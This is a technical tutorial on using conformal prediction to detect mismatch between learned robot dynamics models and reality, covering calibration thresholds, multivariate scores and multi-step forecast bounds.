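# Conformal prediction for detecting when a learned dynamics model stops matching reality

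## Learned dynamics models and the conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error bound around a predictor's output. The user measures the predictor's errors on data it wasn't trained on, then uses them to compute a threshold that the next error should rarely exceed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998. The method makes no assumption about how the predictor works and only a weak assumption about the data. This makes it attractive in robotics and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, because many of these systems plan with a learned model of how the world responds to their actions. An error above the threshold on a new step is evidence that the model no longer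 matches the world.

### Predicting the next state

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that takes the current state of a system and an action and predicts the next state. The state is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a warehouse cart on a straight track, the state could be the cart's velocity alone and the action could be the motor command. The model then predicts the velocity one control step later. Given state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, a model $\hat f$ predicts $\hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(s_t, a_t)$. The one-step prediction error is $\|\hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|$, the distance between that prediction and the state the system reached. Some models predict in a latent space, a compressed representation that they learn from camera images or other raw observations. Researchers usually call these world models.

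Real systems are also noisy. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the environment as a fixed function of state and action plus random process noise, whose size may also depend on state and action. More training data doesn't remove this noise. A model can estimate the noise's spread or output only a single next state, as the model in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) does even when the underlying system is random.

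To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds the model its own output: it predicts the next state, treats that prediction as the current state, predicts again, and so on. The result is a rollout. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, warn that this composition can magnify small one-step errors until the forecast is useless, and propose training a model to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions directly. The magnification is easy to derive. Suppose the one-step error never exceeds $\epsilon$, and suppose that two states a distance $d$ apart lead to predictions at most $Ld$ apart under the same action (the number $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant). If the rollout is already off by $e_h$ after $h$ steps, the next step stretches that gap to at most $L e_h$ and adds a fresh error of at most $\epsilon$, so $e_{h+1}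 \le L e_h + \epsilon$. Starting from zero error, this gives after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate, of order $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$. With a one-step error of 0.01 and $L = 1.2$, the bound after twenty steps is about 1.87, nearly two hundred times the one-step error. With $L = 0.8$, where the dynamics pull neighbouring states together, the bound stays under 0.05. These are worst cases, and the error in a given rollout may be much smaller. But a planner that searches for good actions inside the model tends to find atypical cases where the model's errors make actions look better than they are, which the textbook calls model exploitation.

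### Shields, and three ways for the model to be wrong

Errors of this kind matter most when safety depends on the forecast. A shield, or safety filter, checks the controller's proposed actions at runtime and blocks or replaces those it predicts to be unsafe, to keep the system within a formal specification (*Follow the STARs*, 2025). The shield can treat the controller as a black box, but it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are dangerous in which states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which brought the idea to learning agents, names this need as the main downside of the approach.

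*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a shield that samples many possible futures from a learned dynamics model at every step. If too large a share of them contains a safety violation, the shield replaces the agent's action with one from a backup policy trained only to avoid violations. During a million frames of training on a simulated navigation task, the simplest version of the shielded agent committed about 9,400 violations, compared with about 25,000 for an agent without a shield, and earned slightly less reward.

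Their theorem guarantees that the shield can estimate the probability of staying safe for the next $n$ steps to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if the learned transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones. In every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) must be at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$. For a look-ahead of 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, this limit is 0.0000125, and about 1,060 sampled futures then suffice for 99% confidence. More samples cannot make up for a larger divergence, since they only make the estimate of what happens in the model more precise. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and note that it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space well enough, although a close match in the states that matter for safety might be enough in practice.

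Suppose the cart's model was learned on dry concrete and predicts that the cart can stop within half a metre from 1 m/s. The shield therefore lets the cart come within 0.6 m of a loading dock before forcing the brakes on. If someone spills water and the cart now needs 0.9 m to stop, it hits the dock, even though the shield's calculation was correct under the learned model.

Model mismatch is a systematic difference between what the model predicts and what the system does. Water on the floor is one of three sources of mismatch. The mildest is fitting error, which makes the model somewhat wrong even in familiar conditions because it was trained on finite data and has limited flexibility.

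Predictions are worse for states outside the training data, because no data constrains them there. A common safeguard is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, disagreement among them is a sign that the prediction may be an extrapolation. Frauenknecht and colleagues use such an ensemble only on a subset of states and actions where it is accurate enough, and end a rollout when the estimated information lost to model error exceeds a limit.

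The world may also have changed since the data were collected, for example because the floor is wet, the load is heavier, or a wheel is worn. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey for control engineers by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, gives the gap between simulation and deployment as a similar case. Another response is to keep adapting the model while the system runs. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) does this to track disturbances that vary over time, and sizes the safety margin by the remaining error between the true system and the model.

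Ensemble disagreement does little to reveal that the dynamics have changed. If five models were all trained on dry concrete and the surface changes, they will still predict similar braking distances, and all of them will be wrong, because their inputs, velocity and motor command, look the same as before. The change shows up in the difference between predicted and measured velocity, so a detector needs a threshold for how large that difference must be to count as evidence of a change.

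### From past errors to a threshold

Split conformal prediction, the basic version of the method, resolves this with held-out data. It dates to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and collaborators and has four steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the data and then leave it alone.
2. Set aside another part, the calibration set, with $n$ examples. Compute for each a nonconformity score, a single number that is larger the worse the outcome agrees with the prediction.
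3. Choose a target miss rate $\alpha$, the share of misses that is acceptable. Sort the scores and take the one with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. (The brackets mean rounding up.) This score is the threshold $q$.
4. For a new prediction, form the prediction region: all outcomes whose score is at most $q$. An outcome outside the region is a miss.

For the cart, the natural score is the absolute difference between predicted and measured velocity. When the state has many components, choosing how to reduce the error to one number takes more thought. Suppose 19 calibration examples gave errors of 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 0.19 m/s. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the rank is $\lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest error, 0.18 m/s. If the model predicts 0.50 m/s, the prediction region runs from 0.32 to 0.68 m/s, so a measured velocity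 of 0.60 m/s is a hit and one of 0.75 m/s is a miss.

The $n+1$ in the formula matters in small samples. With ten calibration errors and a 90% coverage target, the formula gives $\lceil 9.9 \rceil = 10$, so the threshold is the largest error, which covers the next error 10 times in 11, or 91%. With $n$ in place of $n+1$, the threshold would be the ninth-smallest error. Nine tenths of the calibration errors lie at or below it, but it would cover the next error only 9 times in 11, or 82%, as the proof below shows.

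It also determines the minimum size of the calibration set. When $k$ is larger than $n$, no score has that rank, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and the region contains every outcome, which makes a miss impossible. Lindemann and colleagues note that avoiding this requires $n$ to be at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 9 examples for a miss rate of 10% and 99 for 1%. The cart's 19 errors are exactly the minimum for 5%, and the threshold is then the largest error, 0.19 m/s.

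### The rank argument

The proof that a threshold computed from past errors also holds for the next one needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the data leaves its joint distribution unchanged. We assume for now that no two of the $n+1$ scores (the $n$ calibration scores and the new one) are equal. Since every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank, so each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$.

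Now compare the new score with $q$, the $k$-th smallest of the calibration scores. If the new score is above $q$, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, so its rank in the full list is $k+1$ or higher. If it is below $q$, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, and its rank is $k$ or lower. The new score therefore stays within the threshold exactly when it holds one of the lowest $k$ ranks out of $n+1$, and

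$$P(S_{n+1} \le q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For the cart this is 18/20, exactly 90%. Coverage is the probability that the true outcome falls in the prediction region, and in general it exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. Equal scores, which a speed sensor that rounds coarsely would produce, can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds.

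The proof does not depend on how accurate the model is. A cart model that predicted 0.5 m/s whatever the command would still get 90% coverage, but its threshold would be so large that the region would be almost uninformative. Process noise needs no separate treatment because the scores already contain it. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* relies on this to cover prediction error and the system's own randomness with one bound. The scores also contain fitting error. If the model is a little wrong everywhere, the calibration scores are larger and the threshold rises to match, so a mediocre fit does not by itself cause more misses than a good one.

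Counting ranks also gives a p-value, which is a finer measure than hit or miss. It equals $(k+1)/(n+1)$, where $k$ is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, the p-value is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. A miss is a new score whose p-value is $\alpha$ or less. On the cart, errors of 0.25 m/s and 5 m/s both have a p-value of 1/20. With 19 calibration points, this is the smallest possible p-value, so no single error can give stronger evidence of change, however large it is.

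### What exchangeability asks for

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than the usual textbook assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Such draws are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent. Data from a moving machine can still easily violate the condition. Nineteen errors from 19 separate runs, picked at random from the cart's normal working days, can reasonably be treated as exchangeable if the new error comes from another such run. Nineteen consecutive errors from one run cannot, because they share a floor, a load and a battery charge. If the battery is draining and the errors are creeping upward, the newest error is more likely than the others to be the largest. A controller that acts on the model's predictions adds a further difficulty, because its choices determine which states come next.

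The guarantee also requires calibration data that were not used for training. Scores on training examples tend to be too small because the model was fitted to them. Using the calibration data to choose between models also breaks the guarantee. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an engineer computes a threshold for each of two trained models, then loses the guarantee by keeping the model with the lower error on the calibration set. Updating the model after calibration causes a similar problem. The training scheme in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* keeps fine-tuning the dynamics model on trajectories from the latest policy, which is sensible for accuracy, but scores computed before the last update belong to a model that is no longer in use.

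### A guarantee on average

The 90% is marginal, meaning that it averages over the randomness in the calibration sample, the state in which the new prediction is made, and the outcome. Lindemann and colleagues give the example of a robot whose scores measure performance over independent runs. The guarantee holds on average over those runs, not for any particular run. They also show how to check the guarantee by repeatedly drawing a fresh calibration set and a fresh test point. In a simulated navigation task with a 95% target, 500 repetitions gave coverage of 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. The 94.7% is within the variation expected by chance in 500 trials.

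The conformal guarantee limits the average miss rate, but the rate can be much higher in some states. Suppose the cart spends 80% of its steps on level floor and 20% on a ramp, where the model is poor. If the region's miss rate is 2.5% on the level and 40% on the ramp, the average is exactly 10%. The guarantee still holds, even though the region misses most often where the cart is most likely to run away. A shield needs coverage in the cart's current state, which is called conditional coverage.

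In general, no method can guarantee coverage in every individual state and still return useful intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every state, for every possible distribution of the data, then whenever the state varies continuously it must return an interval of infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$. To see why, pick any state $x$ and any outcome $y$, and imagine a world identical to the real one except that, with some tiny probability, the system is in exactly state $x$ and the outcome is exactly $y$. In that world, the method must include $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ when the state is $x$. A finite sample will almost never reveal which of the two worlds it came from, so the method must do the same in the real world. Since this holds for every $y$, the interval must be infinitely long with at least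 that probability.

The impossibility result applies to guaranteeing coverage at every state separately. Coverage can be guaranteed in each of a few regions fixed in advance by sorting the calibration examples by region and computing a threshold for each. The cart would get one threshold for the level floor and another for the ramp, with 90% coverage in both. This requires more data, because each region needs at least nine examples of its own, and the 19 errors in the example would barely be enough for two regions. The guarantee within the ramp is still an average, so the miss rate could exceed 10% on a steep stretch at the top.

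The guarantee also averages over the random draw of calibration data, but someone who calibrates a cart does it once and then keeps that threshold. If the scores are independent and continuously distributed, the threshold's long-run coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Coverage is the fraction of the score distribution that lies below the threshold, and for a randomly drawn score this fraction is uniformly distributed. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ calibration scores, so its coverage is distributed like the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers, which has this Beta distribution.

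For the cart, the parameters are 18 and 2, which give a mean coverage of 90%, as intended, and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. True coverage is below 90% in roughly 42% of calibration draws and below 80% in about 8%, so about one cart in twelve would have a miss rate more than twice the intended 10%, even with nothing wrong. A calibration set of 999 reduces the standard deviation to just under one percentage point.

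Raising the target coverage makes it more likely that the threshold from a particular calibration set reaches the original target. One correction that Lindemann and colleagues give adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$ to the target, where $n$ is the number of calibration scores and $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the threshold still covers less than the original target. With 999 scores, a 90% target and $\beta = 0.05$, the threshold moves from the 900th smallest score to the 939th. With 19 scores, the corrected target is over 100%, so the threshold is infinite. The formula is conservative, but a sharper one would not give the cart a finite threshold, because even the largest of its 19 errors has a 13.5% chance of covering less than 90% of future ones, which is above the accepted 5%.

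### When something has changed

The guarantee assumes that conditions stay as they were during calibration. Even then, a cart that makes ten predictions a second at a 10% miss rate will average one miss per second, so a single miss is little evidence that the model has stopped matching reality.

The guarantee of few misses holds only while nothing changes. After a change, the new score is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the proof no longer applies and the miss rate can be high or low. If the 19 calibration errors are typical, a fault that adds 0.2 m/s to every error pushes all of them above the 0.18 m/s threshold, and the cart misses at every step. A fault that adds 0.05 m/s pushes only the six largest over the threshold, for a miss rate near 32%. A heavier load that makes the cart sluggish, and its velocity easier to predict from one step to the next, might halve the errors.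 The misses would then stop, even though the braking distance has grown and the model does not account for it.

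## Scores for predictions of several state variables

The cart's state has so far been its velocity alone, so each prediction error was a single number. With position added, each error is a pair, and pairs have no natural order. For example, an error of 0.3 m and 0.01 m/s is neither larger nor smaller than one of 0.1 m and 0.05 m/s. Conformal prediction has to rank errors, so the nonconformity score turns the error vector $e = s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}$ into one number, $S(e)$. Meyer and Xu (2026), in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, point out that this compression always discards information, and that scores differ in what they discard.

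Any such function keeps the coverage guarantee if the user fixes it before computing the calibration scores, because the rank argument needs only exchangeable scores. The function determines the shape and size of the prediction region, and therefore which faults a monitor can detect. While the model is right, every score gives a miss rate of about $\alpha$. After a fault, the miss rate depends on whether the fault pushes errors out of the region, and a region that is wide in the direction of the fault can still contain them.

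### Metres and metres per second

The simplest score is the Euclidean norm, $\|e\|_2 = \sqrt{e_1^2 + \dots + e_d^2}$ for a state with $d$ variables. Its prediction region is a circle for two variables and a sphere in higher dimensions. For the cart, it adds a squared position error in m² to a squared velocity error in m²/s², so the variable with the numerically larger errors dominates the score.

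Suppose the cart's position and velocity errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.20 m and 0.02 m/s. With a large calibration set and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold on the norm is about 0.33. A worn drive belt then makes the cart run 0.10 m/s slower than predicted, which is five standard deviations of the velocity error. A step with a position error of 0.15 m has a norm of $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.18$, well below the threshold. Over many steps, the miss rate rises only from 10% to about 12%.

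Dividing each error by the typical size of errors in that variable, and then taking the largest, removes the problem:

$$S(e) = \max_j \frac{|e_j|}{\sigma_j}.$$

With $\sigma$ set to 0.20 m and 0.02 m/s, the threshold is about 1.95. The region is a rectangle, 0.78 m by 0.078 m/s, with about a sixth of the circle's area. Faulty steps now score around 5, and more than 99% of them fall outside the region.

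If position were recorded in kilometres, the Euclidean score would be insensitive to position errors instead of velocity errors. Position errors would shrink to about 0.0002, so the norm would depend almost entirely on the velocity error, and a cart a metre from its predicted position would not count as a miss. The scaled score is the same in any units.

A user could also calibrate each variable separately with a target miss rate of $\alpha/d$, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. The separate miss rates then add up to at most $\alpha$, and the region is again a box. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) uses boxes of this kind as a baseline. The method needs at least $d/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples to get a finite threshold for each variable. For ten variables and a 10% miss rate that is 99 examples, while the single scaled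 score needs nine. On the real datasets that Meyer and Xu tried, the Bonferroni boxes were the largest regions in every setting.

Adding a variable to a joint score makes it less sensitive to a fault in any one variable, because the threshold has to rise to allow for chance errors in the others. For a milder belt fault of two standard deviations, a score on velocity alone gives a prediction region that fails to contain the observed value on about 64% of faulty steps. The figure falls to about 55% for the scaled maximum over position and velocity, and to about 35% over ten independent variables. An engineer who knows which variable a likely fault will disturb therefore does better to score only that variable, though this won't detect faults that affect only other variables.

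### Ellipsoids

Errors in different variables often move together. A cart that runs faster than predicted is usually also further along than predicted. A box ignores this, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses it:

$$S(e) = \sqrt{(e - \bar e)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (e - \bar e)}.$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average error and $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors, which describes their spread in each variable and how they vary together. The region is an ellipsoid aligned with the directions in which errors usually fall.

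Suppose the cart's position and velocity errors have a correlation of 0.9. One step leaves the cart 0.30 m ahead of its prediction and 0.03 m/s too fast, both 1.5 standard deviations. Another leaves it 0.30 m ahead but 0.03 m/s too slow. The scaled maximum is 1.5 for both, so both fall inside its prediction region. The Mahalanobis distance is about 1.5 for the first and 6.7 for the second, against a threshold of about 2.1 if the errors are normal. Locked wheels on a wet floor would produce the second pattern, because the wheel sensor reads too low while the cart keeps sliding. However, the Mahalanobis distance makes it harder to detect a fault that pushes both errors in the same direction, as they usually move.

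Henderson, Mazoyer and Gamboa (2024), in *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation*, build the ellipsoid from the joint covariance of inputs and errors, which lets them correct a biased prediction by moving its centre. They prove that if inputs and errors together follow an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, then with enough data the ellipsoid's volume is never larger than that of the Euclidean ball.

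$\hat\Sigma$ is difficult to estimate. A covariance matrix for $d$ variables has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, which is 3 for the cart but 1,378 for a two-armed robot whose joint sensors report 52 numbers. With $d$ errors or fewer, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the score can't be computed. The usual fix is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry, as Henderson and colleagues and Meyer and Xu both do. This makes the score depend on the variables' units again, because the same $\lambda$ is a variance in m² for one variable and in (m/s)² for another, so it makes sense to rescale the variables first. The covariance must also be estimated from different data than the threshold, for the same reason that training data can't be used for calibration. Henderson and colleagues avoid the extra split by including the new point in the estimate and treating it the same way as the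 old ones, which is harder to work out but keeps the scores exchangeable.

The covariance is not the only way to choose the ellipsoid. A minimum-volume method looks for the matrix $\Omega$ that makes the set $e^\top \Omega e \le 1$ as small as possible while it still contains, say, 90% of the errors. Once an error lies outside, how far outside makes no difference to the fit. Zhang (2026), in *Tail-Aware Geometry Learning for Conformal Ellipsoids*, replaces that condition with one on the average of the worst scores:

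$$\min_{\Omega} \; -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Omega \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{mean of the largest } \tau \text{ share of } e_m^\top\Omega e_m \;\le\; 1.$$

The ellipsoid then stretches in the directions where rare large errors occur. The problem also becomes convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. A separate calibration set determines the threshold, so $\tau$ affects only the ellipsoid's shape, not its coverage.

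On three benchmark datasets (gas-turbine emissions, protein structure and house prices) with a 90% target and $\tau = 0.1$, all methods covered about 90%. Zhang measures size by the $d$-th root of volume, a kind of average width. The tail-aware ellipsoids were 1 to 4% wider than the minimum-volume ones, but their misses were less extreme. On the turbine data, the worst tenth of test scores averaged 4.0 times the threshold under the minimum-volume ellipsoid and 2.3 times under the tail-aware one. The averages were 5.6 and 3.8 for protein, and 2.5 and 2.3 for houses. This changes little for a monitor that only records hits and misses. It could help one that also considers how far a score lies above the threshold, because misses that happen by chance would look less like faults.

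### Dividing by the spread the model predicts

Some dynamics models output a mean $\hat\mu$ and a covariance $\hat\Sigma(s_t, a_t)$ for the next state. The score can then use the model's own covariance, which differs from step to step, in place of one fixed matrix. Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, do this for robot planning. Calibration amounts to multiplying the predicted covariance by

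$$\xi = \frac{q^2}{\chi^2_{d,\alpha}},$$

where the denominator is the value that the squared score would stay under with probability $1-\alpha$ if the model's normal distribution were exactly right. For two variables and $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 4.61. A threshold of 3 would give $\xi \approx 1.95$, so the model's variances would need to be almost twice as large.

A single factor for all conditions would be too large where the model is accurate, so the method uses part of the calibration data to fit a decision tree that divides states and actions into regions of similar error. It uses the rest to compute a factor for each region. This is like the separate thresholds for level floor and ramp, except that the method learns the boundaries from the data.

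Marques and Berenson tested calibrated ellipsoids on a simulated vehicle whose state has two positions and two velocities. Their model was exact on ordinary floor, but on slippery patches the vehicle responded 30% more strongly than the model predicted. Over 30 runs in each of four environments, a planner that used the calibrated ellipsoids collided in at most 3% of runs, while the same planner with the model's raw covariance collided in 30 to 83%. This comparison measures the value of calibration but doesn't test ellipsoids against other shapes. The calibration data also came from the test environments, including the slippery patches, so the margins already reflected the mismatch. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), relaxes this requirement by using camera images and data from places that look similar.

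Dividing by predicted spread can hide the errors a monitor is meant to catch. Marques and Berenson observe that, for a given outcome, their score falls as the predicted uncertainty grows. The cart with the worn belt has a velocity error of 0.10 m/s. If the unfamiliar readings lead the model to predict a spread of 0.10 m/s rather than 0.02 m/s, the scaled error falls from 5 to 1 and the step counts as a hit. The same behaviour helps a planner, because a larger predicted spread gives it a wider margin where the model is unsure.

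### Fitted shapes, densities and kernels

Prediction errors can fall into separate groups, and a single box or ellipsoid that covers all the groups also covers the empty space between them. For example, if a predictor assumes that a car approaching an intersection will keep its current turn rate, but the car may go straight, left or right, the errors form three clusters. Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, fit a separate simple shape to each cluster.

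They split the calibration errors in two. On the first half they estimate the density of the errors by placing a small bell curve on each one and adding the curves up. They keep the densest cells of a grid until these hold 90% of the probability, and group the cells into clusters. Around each cluster they fit the smallest shape of a chosen type: an ellipsoid, a box, or a convex hull (the tightest convex shape around the points). Each shape $k$ has a function $f_k(e)$ that is at most zero inside it. The score is

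$$S(e) = \min_k \, c_k f_k(e),$$

where the constants $c_k$ put the shapes on a common scale. The minimum is there because an error needs to lie in only one shape. The second half of the data then fixes the threshold in the usual way, which inflates or shrinks all the shapes together.

The intersection example used 10,000 simulated drives and forecast position five seconds ahead. The regions were 69% smaller than the Euclidean circle for convex hulls, 67% for ellipsoids and 59% for boxes, all at about 90% coverage. In a second test, a neural network predicted the altitude and pitch angle of a simulated F-16 fighter jet avoiding the ground. The regions were 32 to 61% smaller, which Tumu and colleagues attribute partly to the different units of the two variables. Much of the gain at the intersection comes from the three-way split, so a one-step model of a cart, whose errors form a single cluster,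 should gain less. Both tests had only two output variables, and the grid takes much more computation as variables are added.

Density scores replace the templates with an estimated density, $S = -\hat p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. An improbable outcome gets a high score, and the region contains every outcome whose estimated density is above a threshold, so it can have any shape. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) describes several related scores, including one for models that can generate samples but not densities. That score is the distance from the outcome to the nearest sample, and its region is a union of balls. The main weakness of density scores is the density estimate. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that one neural-network version requires sampling from the estimated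 distribution and that the quality of the estimate is hard to judge.

The kernel score of Meyer and Xu is a compromise between density and ellipsoid. It starts from a similarity between two errors, $k(e, e') = \exp(-\|e - e'\|^2 / 2\ell^2)$, which is 1 for identical errors and close to 0 for distant ones. With $m$ stored errors,

$$S(e) = \tilde k(e,e) - \tilde k_*(e)^\top (\tilde K + \gamma I)^{-1} \tilde k_*(e).$$

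Here $\tilde K$ is the $m \times m$ table of similarities among the stored errors, $\tilde k_*(e)$ lists their similarities to the new error, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the tildes mean that averages over the stored errors have been subtracted. The first term is large where few stored errors lie nearby. The second reduces the score in directions where the stored errors vary a lot, as a Mahalanobis distance does. With the plain product $e^\top e'$ as the similarity, the score gives exactly the same regions as the regularised Mahalanobis distance. The standard similarity depends on a Euclidean distance, so the variables need a common scale here too.

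On synthetic data with two curved, dependent outputs, the kernel regions were 9 to 33% smaller than Mahalanobis ellipsoids at equal coverage. The reduction grew as target coverage rose from 90% to 99%, because an ellipsoid has to grow in all directions to include a few extreme errors in one direction. On three real datasets with two to ten outputs, the kernel regions were 9 to 93% smaller. The score that used density alone gave smaller regions than the ellipsoid in almost every setting with up to four outputs, but larger ones in most settings with six or more.

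The same narrowing per variable reduces volume more when there are more variables. The 93% reduction was for eight outputs and corresponds to a region about 28% narrower per variable on average. The 69% reduction in area at the intersection corresponds to a region 44% narrower per variable. Meyer and Xu also tested on protein, blog and house-price data, none of which involves a controlled system.

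### Errors in a latent space

For a world model that predicts compressed camera images, the natural score is the distance between the predicted latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the latent state $z_{t+1}$ that the encoder computes from the next image, such as their mean squared difference $\|z_{t+1} - \hat z_{t+1}\|^2 / D$ over $D$ components. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared this error with the average spread that the world model predicts and with a density score, the negative log-probability of the latent state under a separate model of normal operation.

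The recordings came from a remotely operated two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre, where a failure usually meant a dropped cable. Each run's score was the highest of its smoothed step scores, and calibration used only normal runs, with an 85% target. Predicted spread flagged 95.1% of failed runs, density 91.3% and prediction error 87.5%, while all three passed 87 to 88% of normal runs. These figures are averages over 32 random splits of a very small dataset, with nine failed runs, seven normal runs for calibration and seven for evaluation. One failed run is 11 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst scores. With seven calibration runs, the conformal rank for 85% is $\lceil 8 \times 0.85 \rceil = 7$, so the threshold is the largest of the seven calibration scores.

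Ward and colleagues suggest that predicted spread did better because an unfamiliar situation can still produce a small error by chance. Predicted spread can also reveal changed dynamics, whereas ensemble disagreement does little on a wet floor because the inputs look normal. Their model takes a window of past states and actions as input, and a changed response soon shows up in that window. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, the predicted spread rose when they halved the block's friction or removed it. It also rose when they only changed the block's colour. A detector of model mismatch should distinguish changes in friction from changes in colour, and Ward and colleagues warn that harmless changes, such as a new background, may cause false alarms.

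A mean over latent components gives each one equal weight, although the encoder was trained to reconstruct images, not to track what matters for safety. A slipping cable that fills a few pixels may hardly change the average. Density scores avoid fixed weights by learning which latent states are probable. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a world model that turns random noise into a predicted latent state, given the history and the commanded actions. It runs this process backwards from the observed latent state and scores how improbable the resulting noise is, without generating a prediction.

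### A score for planning, a score for detection

A planner needs the whole region before the outcome is known, to check that no part of it touches an obstacle, which favours convex shapes. Marques and Berenson can rescale the map so that an ellipsoid becomes a circle, then test it against simple obstacles with elementary geometry. Tumu and colleagues use templates because, they report, controllers that repeatedly optimise their next few actions can't handle density regions efficiently. A planner can check a union of three convex shapes one shape at a time. For planning, the evidence favours ellipsoids or a few convex templates, scaled by the model's predicted spread and calibrated locally so that margins grow where the model is poor.

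A monitor only scores the outcome that occurred, so the prediction region can have a complicated shape. A kernel score is as usable as a box if the computer can evaluate it within a control step. It matters more that the scale comes from errors in normal operation and stays fixed, so that a rise in the model's uncertainty cannot hide an error. For a handful of physical variables with plenty of data, the Mahalanobis distance is a sensible default. With little data, the scaled maximum is safer because it needs only one scale per variable.

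There is much less evidence about detection than about region size. Tumu and colleagues, Meyer and Xu, and Zhang all measured how small a region can be at a given coverage, but not how often a changed system leaves it. A smaller region helps detection only if it is narrower in the direction of the fault. Ward and colleagues measured detection on sixteen runs and found predicted spread at least as useful as error. A monitor can use the error, on its fixed scale, and the predicted spread as separate scores, each with half the target miss rate $\alpha$. A growing spread then raises one score without lowering the other, and the chance that either exceeds its threshold on a normal step is still at most $\alpha$.

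## Bounds over several future steps

A planner uses predictions many steps ahead, so it needs a bound on the whole forecast as well as on the next prediction. One-step errors compound in a rollout, and *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) notes that researchers often see them grow multiplicatively.

The error can also grow more slowly. Suppose the cart's model adds a fixed change in velocity for each motor command, and the real cart departs from this by an independent random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. Some of these departures cancel, so after $h$ steps the error has a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{h}$, which is 0.063 m/s after ten steps. If a dragging brake makes every departure 0.02 m/s in the same direction, they add up to an error of 0.2 m/s after ten steps.

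### Whole runs as calibration examples

Errors from the same rollout can't serve as separate calibration examples. The tenth error tends to be larger than the first and builds on it, so reordering them would change their joint distribution. The tenth-step errors of separate runs are exchangeable if the runs are, so each calibration example has to be a whole run. A hundred runs of ten steps give 1,000 errors but only 100 calibration examples. Ten-step windows cut from one long recording don't count as separate runs.

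The target also changes, because a planner needs joint coverage, the probability that the true state stays inside the region at every step. If each step has 90% coverage and the misses are independent, joint coverage over ten steps is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the misses always happen in the same runs, joint coverage is 90%. If no two misses happen in the same run, it is zero.

### Splitting the miss rate

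The simplest remedy, the union bound, assumes the worst of these cases. It gives each of $H$ steps its own threshold with a miss rate of $\alpha/H$, as the Bonferroni correction does for several variables, so the joint miss rate is at most $\alpha$. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) use this bound in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* to steer a robot among pedestrians. They calibrate a neural network's forecasts of the pedestrians' positions, and the planner adds each step's threshold to the distance the robot must keep from the positions forecast for that step.

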